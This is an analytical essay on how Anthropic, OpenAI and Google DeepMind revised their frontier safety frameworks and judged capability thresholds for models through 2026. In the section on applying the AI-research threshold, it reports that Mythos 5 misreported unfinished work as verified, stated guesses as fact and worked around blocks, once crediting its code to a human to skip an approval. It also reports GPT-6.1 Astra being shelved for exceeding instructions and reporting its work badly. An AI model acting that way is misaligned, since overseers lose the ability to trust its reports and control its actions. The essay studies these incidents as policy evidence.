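Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set protection against theft by states as the minimum security for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 includes this protection only among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's own plan for such a model includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and an external review of its Risk Reports.

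In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

Version 2.2 opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept risk acceptable. Version 3.0 omits that sentence, along with the earlier promises to rehearse a pause in training and to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust used to learn of a deployment decision before the company acted on it, but the executives now tell them after approving a Risk Report.

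Anthropic also changed how the policy treats some dangers. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, version 2.2 required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to this. They also note that it removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy without explanation, along with cyberattack ability, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold.

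Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is a public list of nonbinding goals for security and other safeguards. The company will report whether it met them, and it promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the trust gained the power in April to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, the company changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from those that could do damage "far beyond" COVID-19 to those that could do comparable damage. Anthropic has also rewritten its threshold for automated AI research twice and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

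### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It gave each model one score without mitigations and another with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or lower.

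OpenAI used judgement to assign the scores, but the beta described each level. For example, a model was at the high level if it gave someone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a biological threat. To release such a model, OpenAI had to conclude that the mitigated version no longer fitted that description.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped scoring models after mitigation and stopped tracking persuasion. The High and Critical levels now describe what a model can do, and the company decides separately whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This gives a clearer picture of capability, since refusal training hides a dangerous ability without removing it. However, OpenAI also replaced a published definition of how safe a mitigated model had to be, "Medium", with an undefined term, "sufficiently".

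Google DeepMind started from a more flexible position. Its first framework, in May 2024, defined critical capability levels and described several grades of safeguards, but deferred matching safeguards to capabilities. The second version, in February 2025, recommended a security level for each critical capability and introduced safety cases for deployment. Version 3, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation and explicit decisions about whether a risk was acceptable. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added a lower tier of thresholds. Google DeepMind's security recommendations became more specific over time, but the final decision remained a judgement.

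### Can a developer specify safeguards in advance?

Anthropic now considers a list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. This is reasonable, given how quickly the technology has changed. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. A detailed list from 2023 could easily have missed some of the resulting dangers.

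The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that nobody knows all the red lines yet, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company cannot state any. He objects that requiring a "strong argument" does little to restrain a company that decides for itself whether its argument is strong. He adds that even readers who trust Anthropic with that decision may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI with it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate, but until they do, it judges its own.

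Uncertainty about future safeguards is a good reason to leave the methods open, but a weaker reason to leave the required result open. A developer can commit to having protection against state hackers in place before it trains a certain kind of model, and decide later how to provide it. Anthropic had already moved towards commitments of this kind in version 2.0. When it turned protection against state theft into a recommendation in 2026, it knew the target well enough to specify it as a level on RAND's security scale. Cost and competition explain that change better than uncertainty about safeguards does.

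### Are the tests good enough to trigger strict rules?

Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.

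The old policy dealt with this ambiguity by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The company did so and introduced the safeguards. The ambiguity was a bigger obstacle to persuading governments and rivals to act, because a developer that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking them to.

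Strict consequences may also make developers less honest about test results. Williams and Freund explain that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if it would then have to pause or pay for extremely expensive security. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, sees it as an advantage that a Risk Report cannot automatically block a release, because this makes the report more likely to be honest and complete.

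The incentive is a serious problem, but a company could also address it by letting someone who does not profit from the release decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz relays a harsher view from another commentator, aysja, that if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has failed.

### What happens if one company pauses alone?

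Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe than if it had continued, because the risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

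The highest security levels are also very hard to reach. RAND describes its level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic saw little sign of help from the US government, which had shifted its emphasis towards competitiveness and economic growth. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

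The argument depends on how much the company's own model adds to the danger and on what its rivals would do during a pause. It is weaker if the pause would be short, if rivals have similar safeguards, or if the company's own releases make rivals move faster. Every developer can also make the same argument. If three companies each believe they are the most responsible, each has a reason to continue because of the other two, and none pauses.

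Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but point out that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and could have prompted others to address the problem. A Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptably high but justifies deployment anyway will not have the same effect. They also think that a company with Anthropic's view of the problem should campaign harder for regulation. They report that Karnofsky does not expect sufficient regulation soon.

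They nevertheless prefer the revision to the alternatives they consider. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which in its view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could also have kept the promise and then used an exception for careless competitors, but this would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own model added. They first reacted rather negatively to the revision, but came to think that being honest about the constraints was better than leaving in place a commitment the company would not follow.

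### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people relied on for important decisions. For example, someone might have chosen to work for Anthropic instead of a rival because they believed it would stop if it could not make its models safe. Better transparency in later versions would not restore what that person thought they had been promised.

In its defence, Anthropic can point out that it always intended the policy to change and that the board had the power to change it. The promise to pause also always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace. In 2023, it covered only an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From version 2.0 onwards, Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about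 to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

However, version 2.2 put this exception in a footnote near the end, while the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards was at the beginning. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Even Karnofsky, whom they quote, considers the biggest change in version 3.0 to be the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return.

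The more general objection is that a rule does not constrain a company that changes it once compliance becomes difficult. Anthropic's record only partly supports this. By Anthropic's own account, the ASL-3 standard led it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous content, and the full standard was manageable to introduce. But the company relaxed the rule on insiders days before it needed to apply it, and it dropped its promise to pause before reaching the levels where compliance looked hardest. The policy seems to have constrained Anthropic as long as compliance was manageable, which has some value, but a promise to pause matters most when compliance is difficult.

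### How the frameworks treat competitors

Google DeepMind can weigh other companies' public models in a judgement about misuse without having to show that a competitor was careless, announce that it relied on the comparison or get special approval.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

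Anthropic's Appendix A, introduced in version 3.0, instead describes situations in which competitors' behaviour obliges the company to do more. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will catch up soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

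These duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which must be able to dramatically accelerate AI research or do comparable work. A model below that level does not trigger them, however much it might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before it has to delay, so the appendix does not require it to wait when it is unsure what they are doing.

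Mowshowitz noticed that Appendix A leaves out the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with weaker safeguards. He expects Anthropic to proceed in that case. In April 2026, the company revised the policy to say that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations the appendix does not cover. It described the changes in that revision as mostly clarifications. Anthropic remains free to decide whether to pause.

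If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies its decision partly by marginal risk, its Risk Report must also describe the company's efforts to encourage regulation. Mowshowitz welcomes the rule that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report in which marginal risk plays a major role, but he would require their approval for any substantial increase in capabilities.

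### How small increases add up

If developers look only at marginal risk, they can approve every release and still let the total risk climb. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of an AI catastrophe in a given year is 1%, and that a release may raise the current level by up to a tenth. The first release brings the risk to 1.1%. The next developer compares its model with this new level and may therefore raise the risk to 1.21%. If every release goes up to the limit, the risk after *n* releases is:

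> 1% × 1.1ⁿ

| Number of releases | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual risk** | 1.00% | 1.10% | 1.21% | 1.33% | 1.46% | 1.61% | 2.59% |

Ten releases bring the risk to about 2.6%, even though each one passed the test. If five companies made two releases each, none would have broken the rule. The permitted increase also grows, from 0.1 percentage points for the first release to about 0.24 for the tenth, because each developer starts from the risk level that earlier releases created.

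An absolute cap of 1.5% would have allowed the first four releases and stopped the fifth. The developer of the fifth would have had to improve its safeguards or wait until someone reduced the existing risk. A cap like this is hard to apply because someone has to estimate the total risk and track it across companies.

Developers can achieve something similar by fixing the point of comparison. Anthropic's version 2.2 used the online resources available in 2023 as the baseline for deciding whether a model significantly helped people make weapons, so newer AI models did not make the standard easier to meet. In the example, a rule that risk may never exceed its starting level by more than half would be the same as the 1.5% cap.

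OpenAI's conditions should slow the increase in risk, because the company has to remain more protective than the competitor it is responding to. They may not stop it, since ten increases can each be too small to count as "meaningful" and still add up to a large one. Total risk can also fall, for example if new models help defenders more than attackers or if developers improve the safeguards on older models.

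### When the comparison is sound

The marginal argument is sometimes right. Suppose anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with a certain attack, and nobody can recall the copies. If another company withholds an equally capable model with good safeguards, it deprives the public of the benefits but barely hinders attackers, who can use the downloadable model.

The argument works here because the same attackers can already get the same help just as easily. It does not work if the competitor's model is available only to vetted customers, or if the new model can solve a problem that the old one could not. It is also weaker if the competitor would have held its model back had others done the same, because the existing risk then depends partly on the company's own behaviour and the company cannot treat it as fixed.

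Comparisons with competitors are a particularly weak reason to accept risks from a model's own behaviour. A model that might sabotage its developer's work does not become safer just because another company's model might do the same. The two can fail separately, so each adds its own risk. Google DeepMind's framework sensibly does not list competitors' models as a factor for these risks.

Even a sound comparison shows only that stopping one release would achieve little, and the total risk may still be far too high. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it would acknowledge the overall risk and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to act. Under version 3.0, it must report what it has done to encourage regulation, but it no longer promises to invest significantly.

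## What do developers decide when the tests are inconclusive?

A developer has the most freedom when its tests don't settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It can act as if the model has crossed and apply the stronger safeguards, or it can conclude that the model falls short. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied the stronger safeguards to a model that might help amateurs make biological weapons. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that models that might speed up AI research or help experts design new weapons fell short, but still added some safeguards.

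### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having found that the model needed them. Anthropic requires these safeguards for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological or similar weapons. In one trial, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that the model advised novices better than earlier models had, according to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Obsolete article critical of the company.

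The result was inconclusive because a better plan on paper does not show that an amateur could carry it out. In the opening of its announcement, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although that had been possible for every earlier model.

Anthropic's admission that it could not rule out the threshold largely settled the matter, because version 2.2 of its policy required it to treat any such threshold as crossed. The company's discretion was in deciding how much evidence it needed to rule a threshold out.

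With this decision, Anthropic introduced classifiers that block dangerous answers, a bug bounty for people who find ways around them, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, which makes a large file hard to steal unnoticed. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead" and to block some legitimate questions. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

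Anthropic was ready for this decision. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work on the safeguards although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, because it expected that a model might soon. Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard to exclude more insiders eight days before the launch.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating activated the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires at that level, including monitoring of conversations about biology. OpenAI had also prepared for such a rating, announcing a month earlier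 that it expected its coming models to reach High and describing the protections it was building. In February 2026, it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary High rating for cyberattack ability.

### Claude Opus 4.6: could it replace a junior researcher?

In the same month, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic could rule out this threshold without further tests if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. But recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated research tests, so those tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

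Anthropic therefore relied heavily on the opinions of people who used the model. It surveyed 16 of its staff, and by its final count none of them thought Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools. Some had first given a more alarming answer but clarified or withdrew it when the company contacted them.

Researchers who work with a model every day may well notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But 16 people are a small sample, and all of them worked for the company that would have had to act on the answer. Following up on surprising answers is sensible if the company questions reassuring answers just as closely. Otherwise the corrections can only lower the estimate of what the model can do.

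On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". This position is uncomfortable because the policy treats doubt as a reason to upgrade. Under the same version of the policy, Anthropic had erred on the side of caution when it was unsure about Opus 4. For Opus 4.6, it decided that subjective evidence was enough to show that the model was below the threshold. The policy did not specify how strong such evidence had to be.

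A finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have changed fairly little. The policy would have required ASL-3 security and the written case on misaligned models. Anthropic already used ASL-3 safeguards, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its actual finding. It had promised such reports when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely only on its threshold assessments. The report covered much of what the formal case would have, but Anthropic wrote it to keep that earlier promise and avoided declaring the threshold crossed.

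### Mythos 5: help for experts who want a new weapon

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic had to decide whether the underlying model crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists and take a new weapon from design to deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a harmless plant biology exercise as the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could do this. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each teamed up with an expert in using language models. Each team had Mythos 5 and 16 hours to work on protecting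 rice from an engineered fungus.

Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

The exercise was too small to establish that. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have had a one-in-five chance of taking the top two places. The exercise also had no comparison group working without the model, so nobody measured how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The figure of 72.5 days is an expert guess about work that nobody did. Still, a company looking for warning signs had good reason to take this one seriously.

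Other tests gave mixed results. In a task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model had to predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences would work and design better ones. Its average scores exceeded the 75th percentile of 57 skilled participants, and its predictions exceeded the 90th. But in another trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, but the model made arithmetic errors and struggled to go beyond published work.

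Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It gave the most weight to two weaknesses. The model rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new, and it showed poor strategic judgement, for example by carrying out plans despite detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also noted that it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch, and that AI models usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tests.

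Anthropic also pointed out that a user needs a lot of scientific and AI expertise to get the best results from the model. This reason seems weaker, because the threshold concerns well-resourced teams, which could probably supply that expertise. The policy's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities.

The finding also depended on recent wording. Under the April wording, which applied until 26 May, two weeks before the release, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new text asks whether the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a novel weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds like significant help,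 but the model may not have crossed the old threshold, which covered only weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The May revision extended the threshold to less severe harm but required the model to provide more help, and Anthropic's results suggest that Mythos 5 can help experts but not replace them.

Despite its finding, Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers that block requests for advanced biology research and send them to an older model. It planned to give vetted researchers access to the blocked abilities. These measures resemble what its plan requires when a model does cross the threshold.

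However, Anthropic had only its ASL-3 security, not the roughly level 4 protection on RAND's scale that it recommends to the industry for models past this threshold. It thought a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, but it did not believe states were prioritising such attempts. It rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons as low, though higher than for any earlier model, with significant uncertainty.

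If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 crossed the threshold, it would not have had to reach level 4. But its next Risk Report would have had to discuss whether the company met a standard that its existing security was not designed to meet. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that the successor, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of the threshold, again "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version.

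### A new threshold for AI research

Anthropic replaced the threshold that it had applied to Opus 4.6 two weeks after announcing that finding, and then reworded the replacement twice:

| Version | A model crosses the threshold when |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one year |
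| 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's contribution, plausibly because of automated research |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | the same as in 3.1, except that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended pace before AI contributed significantly |

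Version 2.2 also had a higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI development, and the 2026 wordings are closer to that threshold. Anthropic moved the concern about misaligned models to a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work. It believes that several of its past models cross this separate threshold. The revision greatly raised the bar for finding that AI has automated research, but it did not simply remove a warning sign.

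The first of the 2026 wordings, "two years of progress in one", could mean either that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the former. The difference is large, because doubling the amount of research does not necessarily double the results. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of their models grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Twice the normal progress means two such years in one, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

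The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI could be doing a large share of the research while overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress are declining. To see how the two versions treat this case, suppose that an index of AI ability rises by 12 points a year, that it would rise by only 6 without AI's help, and that the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed was 10 points a year.

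| Version | Required pace | Actual pace | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 × 6 = 12 points | 12 points | Yes |
| 3.4 | 2 × 6 = 12 points and 2 × 10 = 20 points | 12 points | No |

In this example, AI is responsible for half of all progress, yet the model does not cross the newer threshold. Anthropic defends this outcome by arguing that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a constant trend may continue. That aim is coherent, but if the other sources of progress stopped declining, the pace could rise quickly, and by then the company would already depend on AI for half its progress.

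The newer wording makes it easier to show that a model has not crossed the threshold. The 10 in the example comes from a historical record, but the 6 is always an estimate because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. Since both conditions must hold, Anthropic can now rule out a doubling from the measured pace alone, without needing that estimate. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold is no easier than before, because someone still has to judge whether automation plausibly caused the change and whether it is likely to lead to more.

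### How Anthropic applied the new threshold

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 against this threshold before the July revision. To judge whether the model could replace its researchers, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses by its staff and grouped the clear mistakes by type. In 41 cases the model presented an unchecked guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it was not, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of those 9, it tried to attribute its code to a human so that the code would need one approval instead of two.

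Some of these mistakes are serious, and they support Anthropic's view that the model was not close to replacing senior staff. The counts alone are weaker evidence because they lack a human comparison. The model made an unchecked guess in 41 of 886 uses (4.6%), but Anthropic did not report how often its human engineers do the same.

Anthropic measured the pace of progress with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview, its predecessor from April. Both models were above the long-term trend by a similar amount. Anthropic reasoned that self-reinforcing progress should have pushed Mythos 5 further above the trend, so Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which progress continued at the old rate. This is a fair reading of the two scores, but their margins of error overlap (157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5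 and 156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview), and two models are not much evidence about whether the rate of progress has changed.

Anthropic also relied on unpublished internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. These showed no sustained doubling, and the company reported that outside tests by METR were consistent with its conclusion.

In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5 and did not cross the threshold either. It reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. By then the extra condition from July applied, so a doubling relative to a world without AI would not have been enough to cross the threshold.

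This finding matters more than it did for Opus 4.6. A model that crosses the current threshold counts as "highly capable", which triggers the duties to delay in Appendix A of the policy and requires an external review if Anthropic heavily redacts the Risk Report.

### Did the developers choose caution only where they were ready?

| Model | What was uncertain | Decision | What followed | Readiness for a finding of "crossed" |
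|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Whether it significantly helped amateurs make weapons | Treat as crossed | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards ready at launch |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Whether it meaningfully helped novices cause severe biological harm | Treat as High | OpenAI's High safeguards for biology | Safeguards ready at launch |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Whether it could replace a junior researcher | Not crossed | A sabotage report under an earlier promise | ASL-3 safeguards in place, but no formal case on misalignment |
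| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Whether it could replace leading weapons specialists | Not crossed | New biology classifiers and vetted access | Misuse safeguards ready, but not the recommended security against states |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Whether AI had doubled the pace of progress | Not crossed | No duties for "highly capable" models | Recommended security against states not shown to be in place |

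The table fits a sceptical reading, in which developers treat a model as having crossed an uncertain threshold only when the safeguards for it are ready. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 is the clearest example because it involved two uncertain thresholds at once. The company found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and treated it as if it had. Safeguards against that danger had existed for a year. Anthropic also placed the model near the threshold for novel weapons, but treated it as if it had not crossed. It was still developing its protections against that danger.

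But the safeguards were ready in 2025 because the companies had funded them in advance, and a framework should make developers prepare for a threshold before a model reaches it. Caution was also sometimes expensive. The new classifiers in Fable 5 prevented paying customers from using some of the model's best biology abilities, and Anthropic admitted that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner. In August 2026, OpenAI paused many Astra workloads because it thought the model might have Critical cyber ability. However, the pause came only weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which would have made any company more careful.

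The rival explanation is that the developers followed the evidence, and the models had crossed the lower thresholds but not yet the higher ones. The 2025 decisions concerned help for amateurs, a relatively low threshold, and the models were doing well on the relevant tests. The 2026 decisions concerned higher thresholds, such as fully replacing a junior researcher, replacing leading weapons specialists or doubling the pace of AI progress. For Mythos 5, Anthropic could also cite specific failures that a competent specialist or researcher would rarely make.

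Both explanations predict nearly the same table, because developers prepare safeguards for the thresholds they expect to reach next. A useful test would be a case where there is strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability and its developer lacks the matching safeguards. Mythos 5 comes closest, but its evidence was mixed. Anthropic published its main results and reasons, which are enough to show that a different finding would also have been defensible. Outside readers cannot see the unpublished measures of research speed or any earlier drafts of the findings, and they cannot tell what Anthropic would have decided if it had already been secure against attacks by states.

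Before the plant biology exercise, Anthropic could have reduced this doubt by writing down which result would count as crossing the threshold. It did set bars for its automated biology tests, and Mythos 5 cleared the main ones for sequence design and prediction. But Anthropic had described those tests as early indicators that were "necessary but insufficient", so clearing the bars did not commit the company to anything.

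## Have these judgements delayed, restricted or stopped releases?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back frontier models in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. The company clearly followed a rule in its framework in only one case, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said its policy had not required it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI cited a general safety "bar" for its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

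| Model | What the company did | Danger it named | Did its framework require this? | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview** (Anthropic) | Kept it from general release, 7 April 2026 | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | No, according to Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, 9 June |
| **GPT-6 Astra** (OpenAI) | Delayed parts of the release in August and limited the cyber functions | Cyberattacks by users or by the model itself | Yes | Broad release from 3 September, with advanced cyber functions for a few testers |
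| **A Muse model** (Meta) | Delayed it, as the company disclosed by mid-September | Safety and security | Unclear | Unclear |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** (OpenAI) | Shelved it in late September | Exceeding its instructions and reporting its work badly | Unclear | None by 18 November |
| **Unnamed frontier models** (Anthropic) | Postponed their general release, as announced on 30 November | Misuse | Apparently not | None when announced |

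In most of these cases, outsiders know who announced the decision but not who made it. OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive the final decision, but the head of safety systems explained the GPT-6.1 decision to the press.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. In testing, the model had found and exploited, without human help, zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. That ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. The partners included Amazon Web Services, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release.

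In the best-known case of a company withholding a model, Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Anthropic's risk assessment under the policy gave it no reason to withhold the model. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe as low or very low for biological and chemical weapons and for misaligned models. It thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even after a general release, but it was far from certain.

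Anthropic removed cyberattack ability from the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. It gave its staff access to the first early version of Mythos Preview the same day. Earlier versions of the policy would not have forced the company to hold the model back either, because they had no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

If Anthropic's executives had decided to sell the model to everyone in April, no clause in the policy would have forbidden it. A critic can say that the policy failed to stop the release that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic could answer that it wrote the policy for the largest catastrophes, and that a wave of break-ins can do great damage without threatening civilisation. That answer is coherent, but it leaves serious harms below that scale to unwritten judgement.

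According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic was the first developer since OpenAI, with GPT-2 in 2019, to initially keep a model from all public use. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution because it did not know what the model would do, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind. Mowshowitz expected "chaos" if anyone with a credit card could have used Anthropic's model.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

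Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The Next Web describes it as a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The April decision therefore delayed the public release of this class of model and changed the terms of release, but did not stop it. In the meantime, the partners could repair flaws and Anthropic could build its new classifiers.

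The US government was less satisfied with the result than Anthropic and restricted Fable 5 soon after the launch. The Next Web dates the model's shutdown to 12 June, three days after the release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains the government's concern. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if users could easily defeat them, the public version might also threaten national security.

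In the week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release.

Anthropic had decided that its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable, but the government disagreed within days. Anthropic had already completed its own process and launched, so the shutdown is not an example of a framework holding back a release. It does show that an outside body with the power to act can judge the same facts differently. The product line continued after the restriction, and by September Anthropic had updated both Mythos and Fable.

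### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began the release on 3 September.

The evidence was much stronger than in the biology and AI research cases. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control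 of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

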